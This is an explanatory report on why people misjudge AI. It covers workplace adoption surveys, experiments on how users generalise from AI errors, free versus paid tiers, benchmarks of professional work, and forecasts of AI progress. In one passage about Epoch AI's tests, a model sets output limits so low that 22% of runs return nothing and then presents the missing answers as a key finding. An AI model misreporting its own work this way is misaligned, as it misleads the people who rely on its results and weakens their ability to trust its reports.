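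The study is more useful for checking the claim that unfamiliarity causes distrust. Experienced users worried about accuracy, ethics and data privacy, much as the non-users in the Gallup and Pew surveys did. Familiarity evidently does not remove these concerns, though the study did not measure whether it reduces them. The study also identified a reason missing from Pew's list and Gallup's four main reasons. For example, a human resources officer might know that a chatbot could write a good letter to a bereaved colleague and still feel that the letter should come from her.

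### Leaders, managers and staff

Leaders use AI much more than the people who work for them. Kemp reports that in organisations that make AI available, 67% of leaders use it at least a few times a week, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors (employees who do not manage anyone). This is probably partly because leaders spend more of their time at a desk, writing, planning and analysing, and common AI tools suit these tasks.

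Frequent use was also more common among employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports the use of AI (78%, compared with 44% of everyone else). The gap was similar for employees who strongly agreed that AI fits well with the systems they use at work (88% compared with 55%), and smaller for those who strongly agreed that AI policies were clear (68% compared with 47%).

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page that tracks AI use at work, calls manager support the strongest driver of widespread adoption, but a survey like this cannot show that support drives adoption. Suppose two payroll clerks start using AI and save several hours a week, and their manager notices and starts encouraging it. Support and use would go together, but the use would have come first. People who use AI every day are also more able to notice that their manager supports it or that it works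 with their software, while a non-user may have no opinion and so not "strongly agree".

Differences between jobs could produce the same pattern. A finance department may have both a manager who likes AI and a lot of work that suits it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that AI users are more likely to hold good-quality jobs already, so a comparison of users and non-users is partly a comparison of jobs. The same problem affects a Gallup result that Revell (2026) describes in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. Among laid-off workers, 62% were non-users, but only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason for the layoff. To find out whether a manager's support increases use, an employer would have to encourage AI in randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest.

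The gap between leaders and staff is wide in Britain too. In April 2026, King's College London surveyed 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with at least 11 employees, alongside its sample of workers. It found that 71% of the decision-makers were excited about AI making jobs in their organisation easier or more interesting, while only 35% of workers felt this way about their own job.

Decision-makers and workers also disagreed about the benefits. In businesses that use AI, 86% of decision-makers said it had improved productivity, while 33% of workers who use AI said it made them better at their job and 47% said it made no difference. But the two groups were asked different questions. A clerk who finishes her reports faster but no better could say that AI makes no difference to how good she is at her job, while her employer records a gain in productivity. The decision-makers also weren't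 the employers of the workers surveyed, so some of the disagreement may reflect different workplaces.

Leaders' greater enthusiasm does not seem to come from seeing fewer mistakes. Among those who use AI, 30% of decision-makers and 30% of workers reported that it had produced work with factual errors, and 20% of decision-makers and 18% of workers reported made-up sources or statistics.

The difference more likely comes from what each side stands to gain or lose. Half of the decision-makers said that if AI meant their organisation needed fewer staff, they would see the cuts as a straightforward business decision or a positive step. Among workers, 38% were worried about AI replacing them. A worker can therefore believe that AI works well and dislike it for that reason. O'Brien and Sanders report that 18% of US employees thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job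 within five years. The share was 23% in organisations that had adopted AI.

Poor communication may add to the problem. In the King's College London survey, 42% of workers said their employer had given no clear guidance on whether to use AI, yet 88% of decision-makers were confident they understood how employees were using it. The university did not ask non-users for their reasons, so its results cannot show whether the lack of guidance keeps people from starting to use AI.

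### Changes since February

Gallup found that US workplaces adopted AI faster than their employees did between February and August 2026. The share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI tools rose from 41% to 49%. The share using AI at work at least a few times a year rose from about half to 53%, and the share using it at least a few times a week rose from 28% to 32%. Support from managers also rose by four points in the second quarter.

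If lack of access had been the main obstacle, non-use should have fallen faster. But employees may need more than a few months to start using a new tool, and some were using AI before their employer provided it. Gallup has not published new reasons for non-use with the August figures, so it is unclear whether people who still don't use AI have the same objections as in February.

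## Experiments on how people guess what AI can do

A payroll administrator who watches a colleague use a chatbot for one task will probably guess whether it could do others, since nobody can try it on everything. People make similar guesses about each other, and they are usually right to assume that someone who fails at an easy task will also fail at harder ones, and that someone who manages a hard task can manage easier ones.

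Some invented figures show why the rule works. Suppose half of the applicants for a bookkeeping job are good and half are poor. Good bookkeepers get a simple sum right 99% of the time and poor ones 90%. Good bookkeepers get a hard tax question right 60% of the time and poor ones 20%. If an applicant gets the sum wrong, the chance that she is a poor bookkeeper rises from 50% to 91%. If she gets the tax question wrong, it rises only to 67%, because many good bookkeepers get it wrong too. A right answer to the sum raises the chance that she is good only to 52%, while a right answer to the tax question raises it to 75%.

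The rule depends on people finding roughly the same things hard. AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, so the rule may mislead anyone who applies it to a chatbot.

### What people infer from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 guesses of this kind, collected through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test AI, in subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and business.

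In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most answers did not change people's estimates, which is sensible because a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages and used BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. The data are good for studying how people generalise, but they can't show how often an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes someone's opinion.

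Vafa and colleagues also trained BERT to predict, from the text of two questions, whether people would revise their estimate. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People evidently generalise in fairly consistent ways.

Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted chance that people would change their minds averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on what people would expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds. The same pattern applies to the simple sum and the tax question.

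### How a more capable model can mislead a cautious user

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both get every arithmetic question right. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Someone who tries the weaker model might use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. But after seeing the stronger model solve an advanced problem, a user might assume that it can do all mathematics. If they then give it ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, ten of its 30 answers will be wrong.

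To look for this problem in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with the confidence that BERT predicted people would have in them. For each question, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is people's confidence that it would be right, from 0 to 1. The score for the question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score is high when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The number α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. An α of 1 represents someone who uses AI whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an α of 99 represents someone who uses it only when they are at least 99% sure it is right. The researchers then scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

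When α was 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569. When α was 99, it had the lowest, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, however. At that setting, nearly all of the score comes from wrong answers, so the figures imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, in every model's wrong answers. Because of the scaling, making fewer mistakes also barely improves a model's score. A cautious user might still have encountered fewer errors with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

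### Judging AI by what people find difficult

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for these guesses, which they call human projection. In their model, people think of an AI as having one general level of ability, much as a student has in a school subject, and they judge how hard a task is for AI partly by how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

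A person judges AI entirely by how hard tasks are for AI if λ is 0, and entirely by how hard they are for people if λ is 1.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. An average of about 42 adults answered each question, and the researchers measured its difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it got roughly a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a question did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

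In one experiment, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, while another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups also tried each question themselves and earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its actual accuracy. But the estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, even though ChatGPT's accuracy stayed level. So people can judge AI's overall accuracy correctly and still choose the wrong tasks for it.

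For every 10-point rise in difficulty, estimates fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. This difference may reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics rather than an allowance for ChatGPT being a machine, because among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for a person fell by 3.5 points.

In the next part, about 800 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and estimated again. The results imply that a failure on one of the easiest questions lowered confidence by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. A success on a hard question raised confidence by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. The effect of a success may be larger partly because the question people had to predict was also hard, so it resembled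 the hard question they had just seen.

### From beliefs to choices

Wrong guesses matter at work if they lead people to give AI the wrong tasks. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants chose whether a person or an AI would attempt each of 60 math problems, and saw after each choice whether the problem was solved correctly. The AI's success rate was 66% on both easy and hard problems, while the human success rate was 78% on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

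Half of the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The others used the same AI presented as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black box group, while 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group chose the best policy. In an earlier, larger sample, fewer people also gave the black box both kinds of problem, but the share who chose the best policy did not rise. The researchers attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people, and in the second sample they labelled the problems as grade school or high school level. The improvement in best choices was therefore found only among 117 people who saw one version of the instructions.

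One field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer that staff have checked. Dewey's answers are reliable, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For some parents, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a person might make, such as replying to a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. Other parents saw answers that were equally useless but stranger, such as a reply about baby food.

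Parents' confidence in the chatbot fell by 80% more after strange mistakes than after less strange ones, and their trust fell by 75% more. When the researchers offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the rest. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. These percentages amount to about six people and 15, so the difference in use is unreliable. But the choice of link is good evidence that how strange a mistake looks can affect whether people want to use a tool, even when the strange mistake is no worse.

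Dreyfuss and Raux's model also shows why people who never use AI may keep a mistaken opinion of it. They see no results that could contradict even a very pessimistic belief. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who use AI only for tasks they consider safe. If AI improves at the tasks they avoid, they do not find out. Both mathematical models assume that people learn only from their own use, but real workers also learn from colleagues and the news.

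### A wrong sum and a well-written summary

Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot to add up seven invoices and it gets the total wrong. She decides that it isn't very capable and that it couldn't review a supplier's contract, because she thinks that is harder than adding.

Her mistake is to treat the wrong total as a sign of low ability in general. That would be fair with a bookkeeper, because few people who can do difficult office work get simple sums wrong. But suppose that chatbots that are good at reviewing contracts and chatbots that are bad at it both get 5% of such sums wrong. Then the wrong total is no evidence of how well this one reviews contracts. Contract review is also clearly harder than addition for people, but it may not be for chatbots.

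The clerk would still be right not to let the chatbot add up the payments due under the contract. Her conclusion about contracts might be true, since a chatbot can overlook or misread a clause. But she would learn more by giving it a contract she knows well and checking what it finds.

Now suppose she first sees a clear, well-organised summary of the contract. She decides that the chatbot must have understood the contract and lets it calculate the penalty for late delivery. If a colleague had written the summary, she would have some reason for confidence, because people who don't understand a contract usually struggle to explain it clearly. But a chatbot can write fluently even when it is wrong. If 99% of its accurate summaries and 99% of its inaccurate ones read well, she can't use the quality of the writing to judge whether a summary is accurate.

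There is evidence for both parts of this second mistake. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, people who saw that an unnamed language model had answered an economics problem correctly became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question. When the researchers gave both questions to the model Llama-2, it got the economics problem right and the arithmetic wrong.

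### Expecting too much on simple tasks

The clerk's second mistake is to expect too much of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, from May 2026, found that people often do this with very small tasks. Its three experiments, all with GPT-4o, had 2,691 participants in total. The 24 tasks took less than five minutes each and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message. The study comes from the same team as the timing experiment by Yu and colleagues, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

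In the first experiment, 498 people each did four tasks with a chatbot just below the answer box. They used it for 47% of the tasks, although a separate group had said they would use AI for only 33%. The gap was wider for the easier versions of the tasks (38% compared with 20%) than for the harder versions (57% compared with 46%).

The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But they asked people how they would prefer to do the task, which is not quite the same as asking them to predict what they would do. The chatbot was also on the same page as the task, which may have tempted people to try it. Anyone who typed even one message counted as a user, including some who were only curious or wanted to check their own answer.

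The second experiment randomly assigned 1,001 people to work with AI or alone and compared their results with the predictions of 600 others.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by using AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Reduction in mental effort (7-point scale) | 0.90 points | 0.62 points |

The 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier versions, people with AI took about 70 seconds, compared with about 60 for people without it. Those with AI spent more time writing the request than reading the reply, even though 41% of the requests were copied from the instructions. People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, and they expected help from another participant to save only about 11 seconds, so the error was specific to AI. AI made the tasks feel easier, but by less than people expected.

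Brief experience with AI did not correct the error. In the third experiment, with 592 people, those who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured these effects straight after the first two tasks, so the greater use of AI may be a short-lived habit.

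A worker who thinks a chatbot wouldn't save her time on a two-line email may therefore be right. The study doesn't cover an hour's work on a spreadsheet, where writing the request would take a much smaller share of the time.

### Newer experiments and newer models

Nobody appears to have exactly repeated the experiments of Vafa and colleagues or Dreyfuss and Raux with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

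More errors led to lower bids, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that mistakes on easy tasks always do more harm, although it does not rule out a small effect. The participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to learn, while Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one before revising their estimates.

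People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five errors on complex ones. After the simple errors, they also bid about 9 cents less than people who follow AI closely did. This result may matter more for non-users, but it needs a dedicated test because the researchers had not planned the analysis and people who ignore news about AI may still use it.

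People also carry expectations from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For each 10 points higher that someone estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. A sceptical worker might therefore need to see many good answers before changing her mind.

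Newer models also fail less often at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, while people who answered one version of each question got 91% right. But when each of those five models answered four versions of a question, four times each, it got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the questions on average. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. A clerk who tries one of these models is therefore more likely to see it misread a photographed receipt than fail at a simple sum, and a single mistake is even weaker evidence of how it usually performs.

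Teaching people where AI fails may help them predict its mistakes. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use AI for each of 20 exam questions, described the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its mistakes, and people without graduate-level training in computer science improved more than the others. But participants became worse in four subjects, including statistics and moral questions, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, the model was GPT-3.5, and the study had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without the teaching.

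### The people missing from these experiments

Vafa and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux, Anthis and colleagues, and the May 2026 study all recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid tasks. Some matched their samples to the US population on traits such as age, sex and race, but that does not make the participants typical in their use of AI. People who use Prolific are used to working with unfamiliar software, and many have probably tried a chatbot. A care worker or warehouse supervisor who avoids computers outside work is unlikely to be among them.

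None of the main results cover non-users separately. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted some of their results for familiarity with AI, but that does not show how people who have never used it would respond. The experiments also showed every participant AI answers, while someone who never opens a chatbot may have seen only a few absurd mistakes shared online. When guessing what AI finds difficult, she might rely more than the participants did on what people find difficult, because she has less other evidence, or she might have no expectations at all.

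Most participants also risked only a few cents by trusting AI too much or too little, so their choices are weak evidence of whether someone at work would rely on a chatbot for help with a payslip.

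## Opinions formed on old and free versions of AI

On 9 April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, tried to explain why people disagree so much about what AI can do. He wrote that many people had tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and still judged AI by what they saw then. They laughed at ChatGPT's invented facts and at videos of its voice mode failing easy questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. But those versions were a poor guide to the newest agents, especially OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

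Karpathy added that even someone who paid $200 a month would see much less improvement in search, writing and advice than in programming, mathematics and research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes his conclusion that both impressions of AI are accurate. The free voice mode does get easy questions wrong, and the paid version of Codex can spend an hour reorganising a whole program.

A payroll administrator who used free ChatGPT in 2025 could therefore still be roughly right about how well AI writes letters, since that may not have improved much. But her view of what AI can do in other parts of her job could be badly out of date, because she has probably never seen an agent open a folder of timesheets and check them against the payroll.

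### Why programming improved fastest

Karpathy gave two reasons, one about training and one about money. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In programming, the score can depend on whether the code passes a test, which a computer can check millions of times without human help. A letter explaining a pay cut has no such test, because people have to read it and may disagree about its quality.

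But some non-technical work is also easy to check. In payroll, a tax deduction is either correct or incorrect, and the month's payments have to add up to the total that leaves the bank. If Karpathy is right about training, AI should improve faster at these calculations than at the letters that explain them. Someone who thinks of AI as a copywriting tool would expect the opposite. Some payroll questions are harder to turn into training exercises. For example, whether an absence counts as paid leave may depend on an unrecorded conversation with a manager.

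As for money, Karpathy argued that AI companies put most of their effort into what business customers value most, and that search, writing and advice rank low. Workers in less lucrative fields would then wait longer for improvements. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is based on similar reasoning. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they drew its 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. The chosen fields include finance and law as well as chip design and software, so a clerk in a law firm might benefit sooner than one in a town hall. But the list reflects what SemiAnalysis considers valuable, and AI companies may choose differently.

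In September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. Advertising these tasks suggests that the company expects to make money from clerical work.

### Who uses free and paid versions

The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults in March 2026 (*AI is a common workplace tool*, 2026). Half of them had used AI in the past week. Among employed users, 38% of those on a free tier used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employer paid.

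These percentages describe how each group uses AI, not how large it is, but they allow a rough estimate of size. Across all employed users, about half used AI at least as much for work. That average implies that about 40% of employed users were on a free tier if everyone with a paid version had bought it themselves, or about 68% if employers had paid for all of them. The true share is probably between these figures, so Karpathy was right that a large part of people's experience comes from free versions.

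The survey can't show that a subscription makes people use AI more at work. Epoch AI points out that employers may buy subscriptions and also build AI into the company's routines, or that workers may reach the limits of the free tier and ask for something better. Paid tools also aren't always powerful. Microsoft Copilot was the most common paid tool in the survey, probably because Microsoft bundles it with office software that employers already buy. A clerk with a Copilot licence could count as a paid user without ever having seen an agent like Codex.

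Using the strongest model may make little difference to everyday requests. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top public model, is not noticeably better for most purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, the model below it, and that the difference appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one writer's impression of two strong models, so it doesn't show how much someone would gain by upgrading from a free tier.

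When someone tried an AI tool matters as well as whether they paid for it. Someone who used free ChatGPT in 2023 could not upload a spreadsheet or have it search the web, because OpenAI did not open either feature to free users until May 2024. People can also use an old model without knowing it. Willison notes that in April 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which suggests a model about two years old. Many people would expect an AI they can talk to would be the smartest one available.

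It is harder to establish how many non-users have tried only older versions of AI. Epoch AI's results cover people who had used AI in the past week, so they do not show when others last used a chatbot. Gallup gave a figure for non-users who had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, but did not say when they had tried it. A trial from 2023 would fit Karpathy's explanation much better than one from the month before the survey.

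People who have never tried a chatbot can still pick up an outdated impression of AI second-hand. The payroll administrator, for example, might watch the car wash video, which shows a weak model, and assume it shows what AI in general can do.

### Tests on professional work

Several tests now measure how well AI does work that people are paid for. OpenAI's GDPval, first published in September 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, accounting and law. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the index's results for July 2026.

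OSWorld 2.0, described in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), tests agents on long computer tasks that involve several programs. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, most recently in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

| Test | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | At least as good as the professional in 83% of comparisons |
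| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | At least as good as the professional on 15.8% of projects |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, by July 2026 | 20.6% of tasks fully correct, or 54.8% with partial credit |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 72.6%, probably with partial credit |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Average score of 82%, but no task up to the standard for employees |

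The results differ so much mainly because the tests use different work and count success differently. In GDPval, the model gets clear instructions and the files it needs, and has to produce something like a report or a spreadsheet. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 freelance projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. That averages at least 25 hours and nearly $600 per project, and many of the projects involve animation, architecture or audio. A payroll administrator's work looks more like GDPval's tasks, except that she has to gather the right files herself.

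AI's results on the freelance projects have improved quickly. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025 and on about 38 by July 2026. People judge these projects, without the automatic test that Karpathy thought so important, so the rise is some evidence that AI is also improving at work that is hard to check. But the projects also include web applications and data analysis, which may account for part of the improvement.

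The researchers tested the models under conditions that nobody on a free tier would have. They ran each model as an agent on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, gave it up to 24 hours per project and allowed Fable 5 a budget of $150. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Even so, the Center for AI Safety judges that none of the three examples it published from Fable 5 would pass as finished work. One was an engagement ring with crudely rounded prongs.

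A quick look at the results of another project would have been misleading. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the picture should have been based on was a crude, misshapen block. The researchers also built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. They attribute the difference to the AI judge's difficulty operating the software needed to inspect the files.

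OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to clerical work. Its 108 tasks include document preparation, financial analysis and administrative support, and a typical one would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Clark quotes the researchers' finding that agents struggled most when they had to track many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changing requirements, and payroll involves all three. Partial credit is also less useful in payroll than it sounds. If an agent updates 57 of 60 employees' records correctly, three people will get the wrong pay, and the administrator won't know which three until she has checked all 60.

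An opinion of AI formed in 2025 is probably out of date for shorter computer tasks. The highest scores on the original OSWorld, where a typical task took a person two minutes, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. Agents are also getting faster at long tasks. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, versus 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored seven points higher.

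Epoch AI holds models to the standard it expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round of tests in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models tested met the standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

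In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models, an error that would have been easy to miss. Hong and colleagues found that AI generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. This fits Karpathy's argument about training.

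The finding that no model met the standard on any task makes AI seem less useful than it is. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If researchers drop the tasks that AI can do, only tasks that it can't do will remain. Epoch AI also tested whether a model could replace a person on a task, and a model that fails at this might still save the person time. The results therefore support workers who think AI could not do their jobs alone, but give much less support to the 39% of Gallup's non-users who did not believe AI could assist with their work.

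### A wrong answer that became right

A belief about AI can become true without the person who holds it learning anything. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes a true-or-false quiz by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. The polling firm Echelon Insights gave it to 1,547 US adults, probably around the end of 2021. Only 16% reached the pass mark of 12 correct answers out of 20. Most respondents (79%) said AI could write basic software programs by itself, which the institute marked as wrong.

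The institute's answer was already debatable. In July 2021 OpenAI had reported that an early code-writing model, also called Codex, solved 29% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt and 70% when given 100 attempts at each. Whether that counts as writing basic programs "by itself" depends on how often the model has to succeed and who picks the attempt that works. By November 2022 anyone could ask ChatGPT for a short program and often get one that worked. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67% of the same problems at the first attempt. So "true" became the right answer at some point between mid-2021 and early 2023.

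The 79% may not have been well informed. Few had probably heard of Codex, and some may have assumed that computers write software. They also seem to have expected a lot of AI in general. In the same quiz, 64% thought it could transcribe conversations as well as an adult, and 43% thought it could understand cause and effect. The institute counted both answers as wrong.

The pass rate is a poor measure of what people knew. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass about 25% of the time, which is better than the adults did. The adults could also answer "don't know", which earned nothing even when it was the most sensible reply. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, was unsure about some questions, including whether AI can analyse chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. He had worked on a system that performed about as well as people did,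 but knew that such systems often do worse outside the laboratory. A researcher who reused the quiz now with its original answers would mark some of the best-informed people wrong.

### Forecasts that were too low

People who follow AI closely have misjudged it too. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low.

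| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
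| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

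We can infer little about office work from these misses, however. The largest are in mathematics and programming, where Karpathy said progress was fastest. The forecast for the table's only measure of everyday work was too low by less than two percentage points. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone could have been wrong by decades about mathematics but roughly right about how much AI would change a payroll department by 2026.

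### What experts and the public expect

The US public expects less from AI than AI experts do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, reports that 74% of AI experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. It also reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

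But both questions are about AI's future effects, and people who think highly of its abilities can still expect bad results, such as losing their jobs. Among the public, 64% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. The public even expected more of AI in one respect, since 40% thought it would think for itself within 20 years, while about half of the experts considered this unlikely.

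Pew's questions about single occupations come a little closer to measuring perceived capability, because people who expect AI to replace workers presumably think it can do much of their work. On these questions, the experts did not always expect more of AI than the public did.

| Occupation | Experts who expect fewer jobs | US adults who expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
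| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |

Knowledge of AI is also unlikely to explain all of the experts' optimism. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women thought AI would be good for the United States. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on AI and other subjects, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, points out that the experts study AI or work in the industry. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that people who expect AI to do harm might not choose such work.

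Many other people have no settled view. When asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 33% of the public were not sure, while 43% expected harm and 24% expected benefit. Yam compares those who were not sure to undecided voters, whose opinions may change as AI develops and the news about it changes.

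## Whether people who know less about AI trust it less

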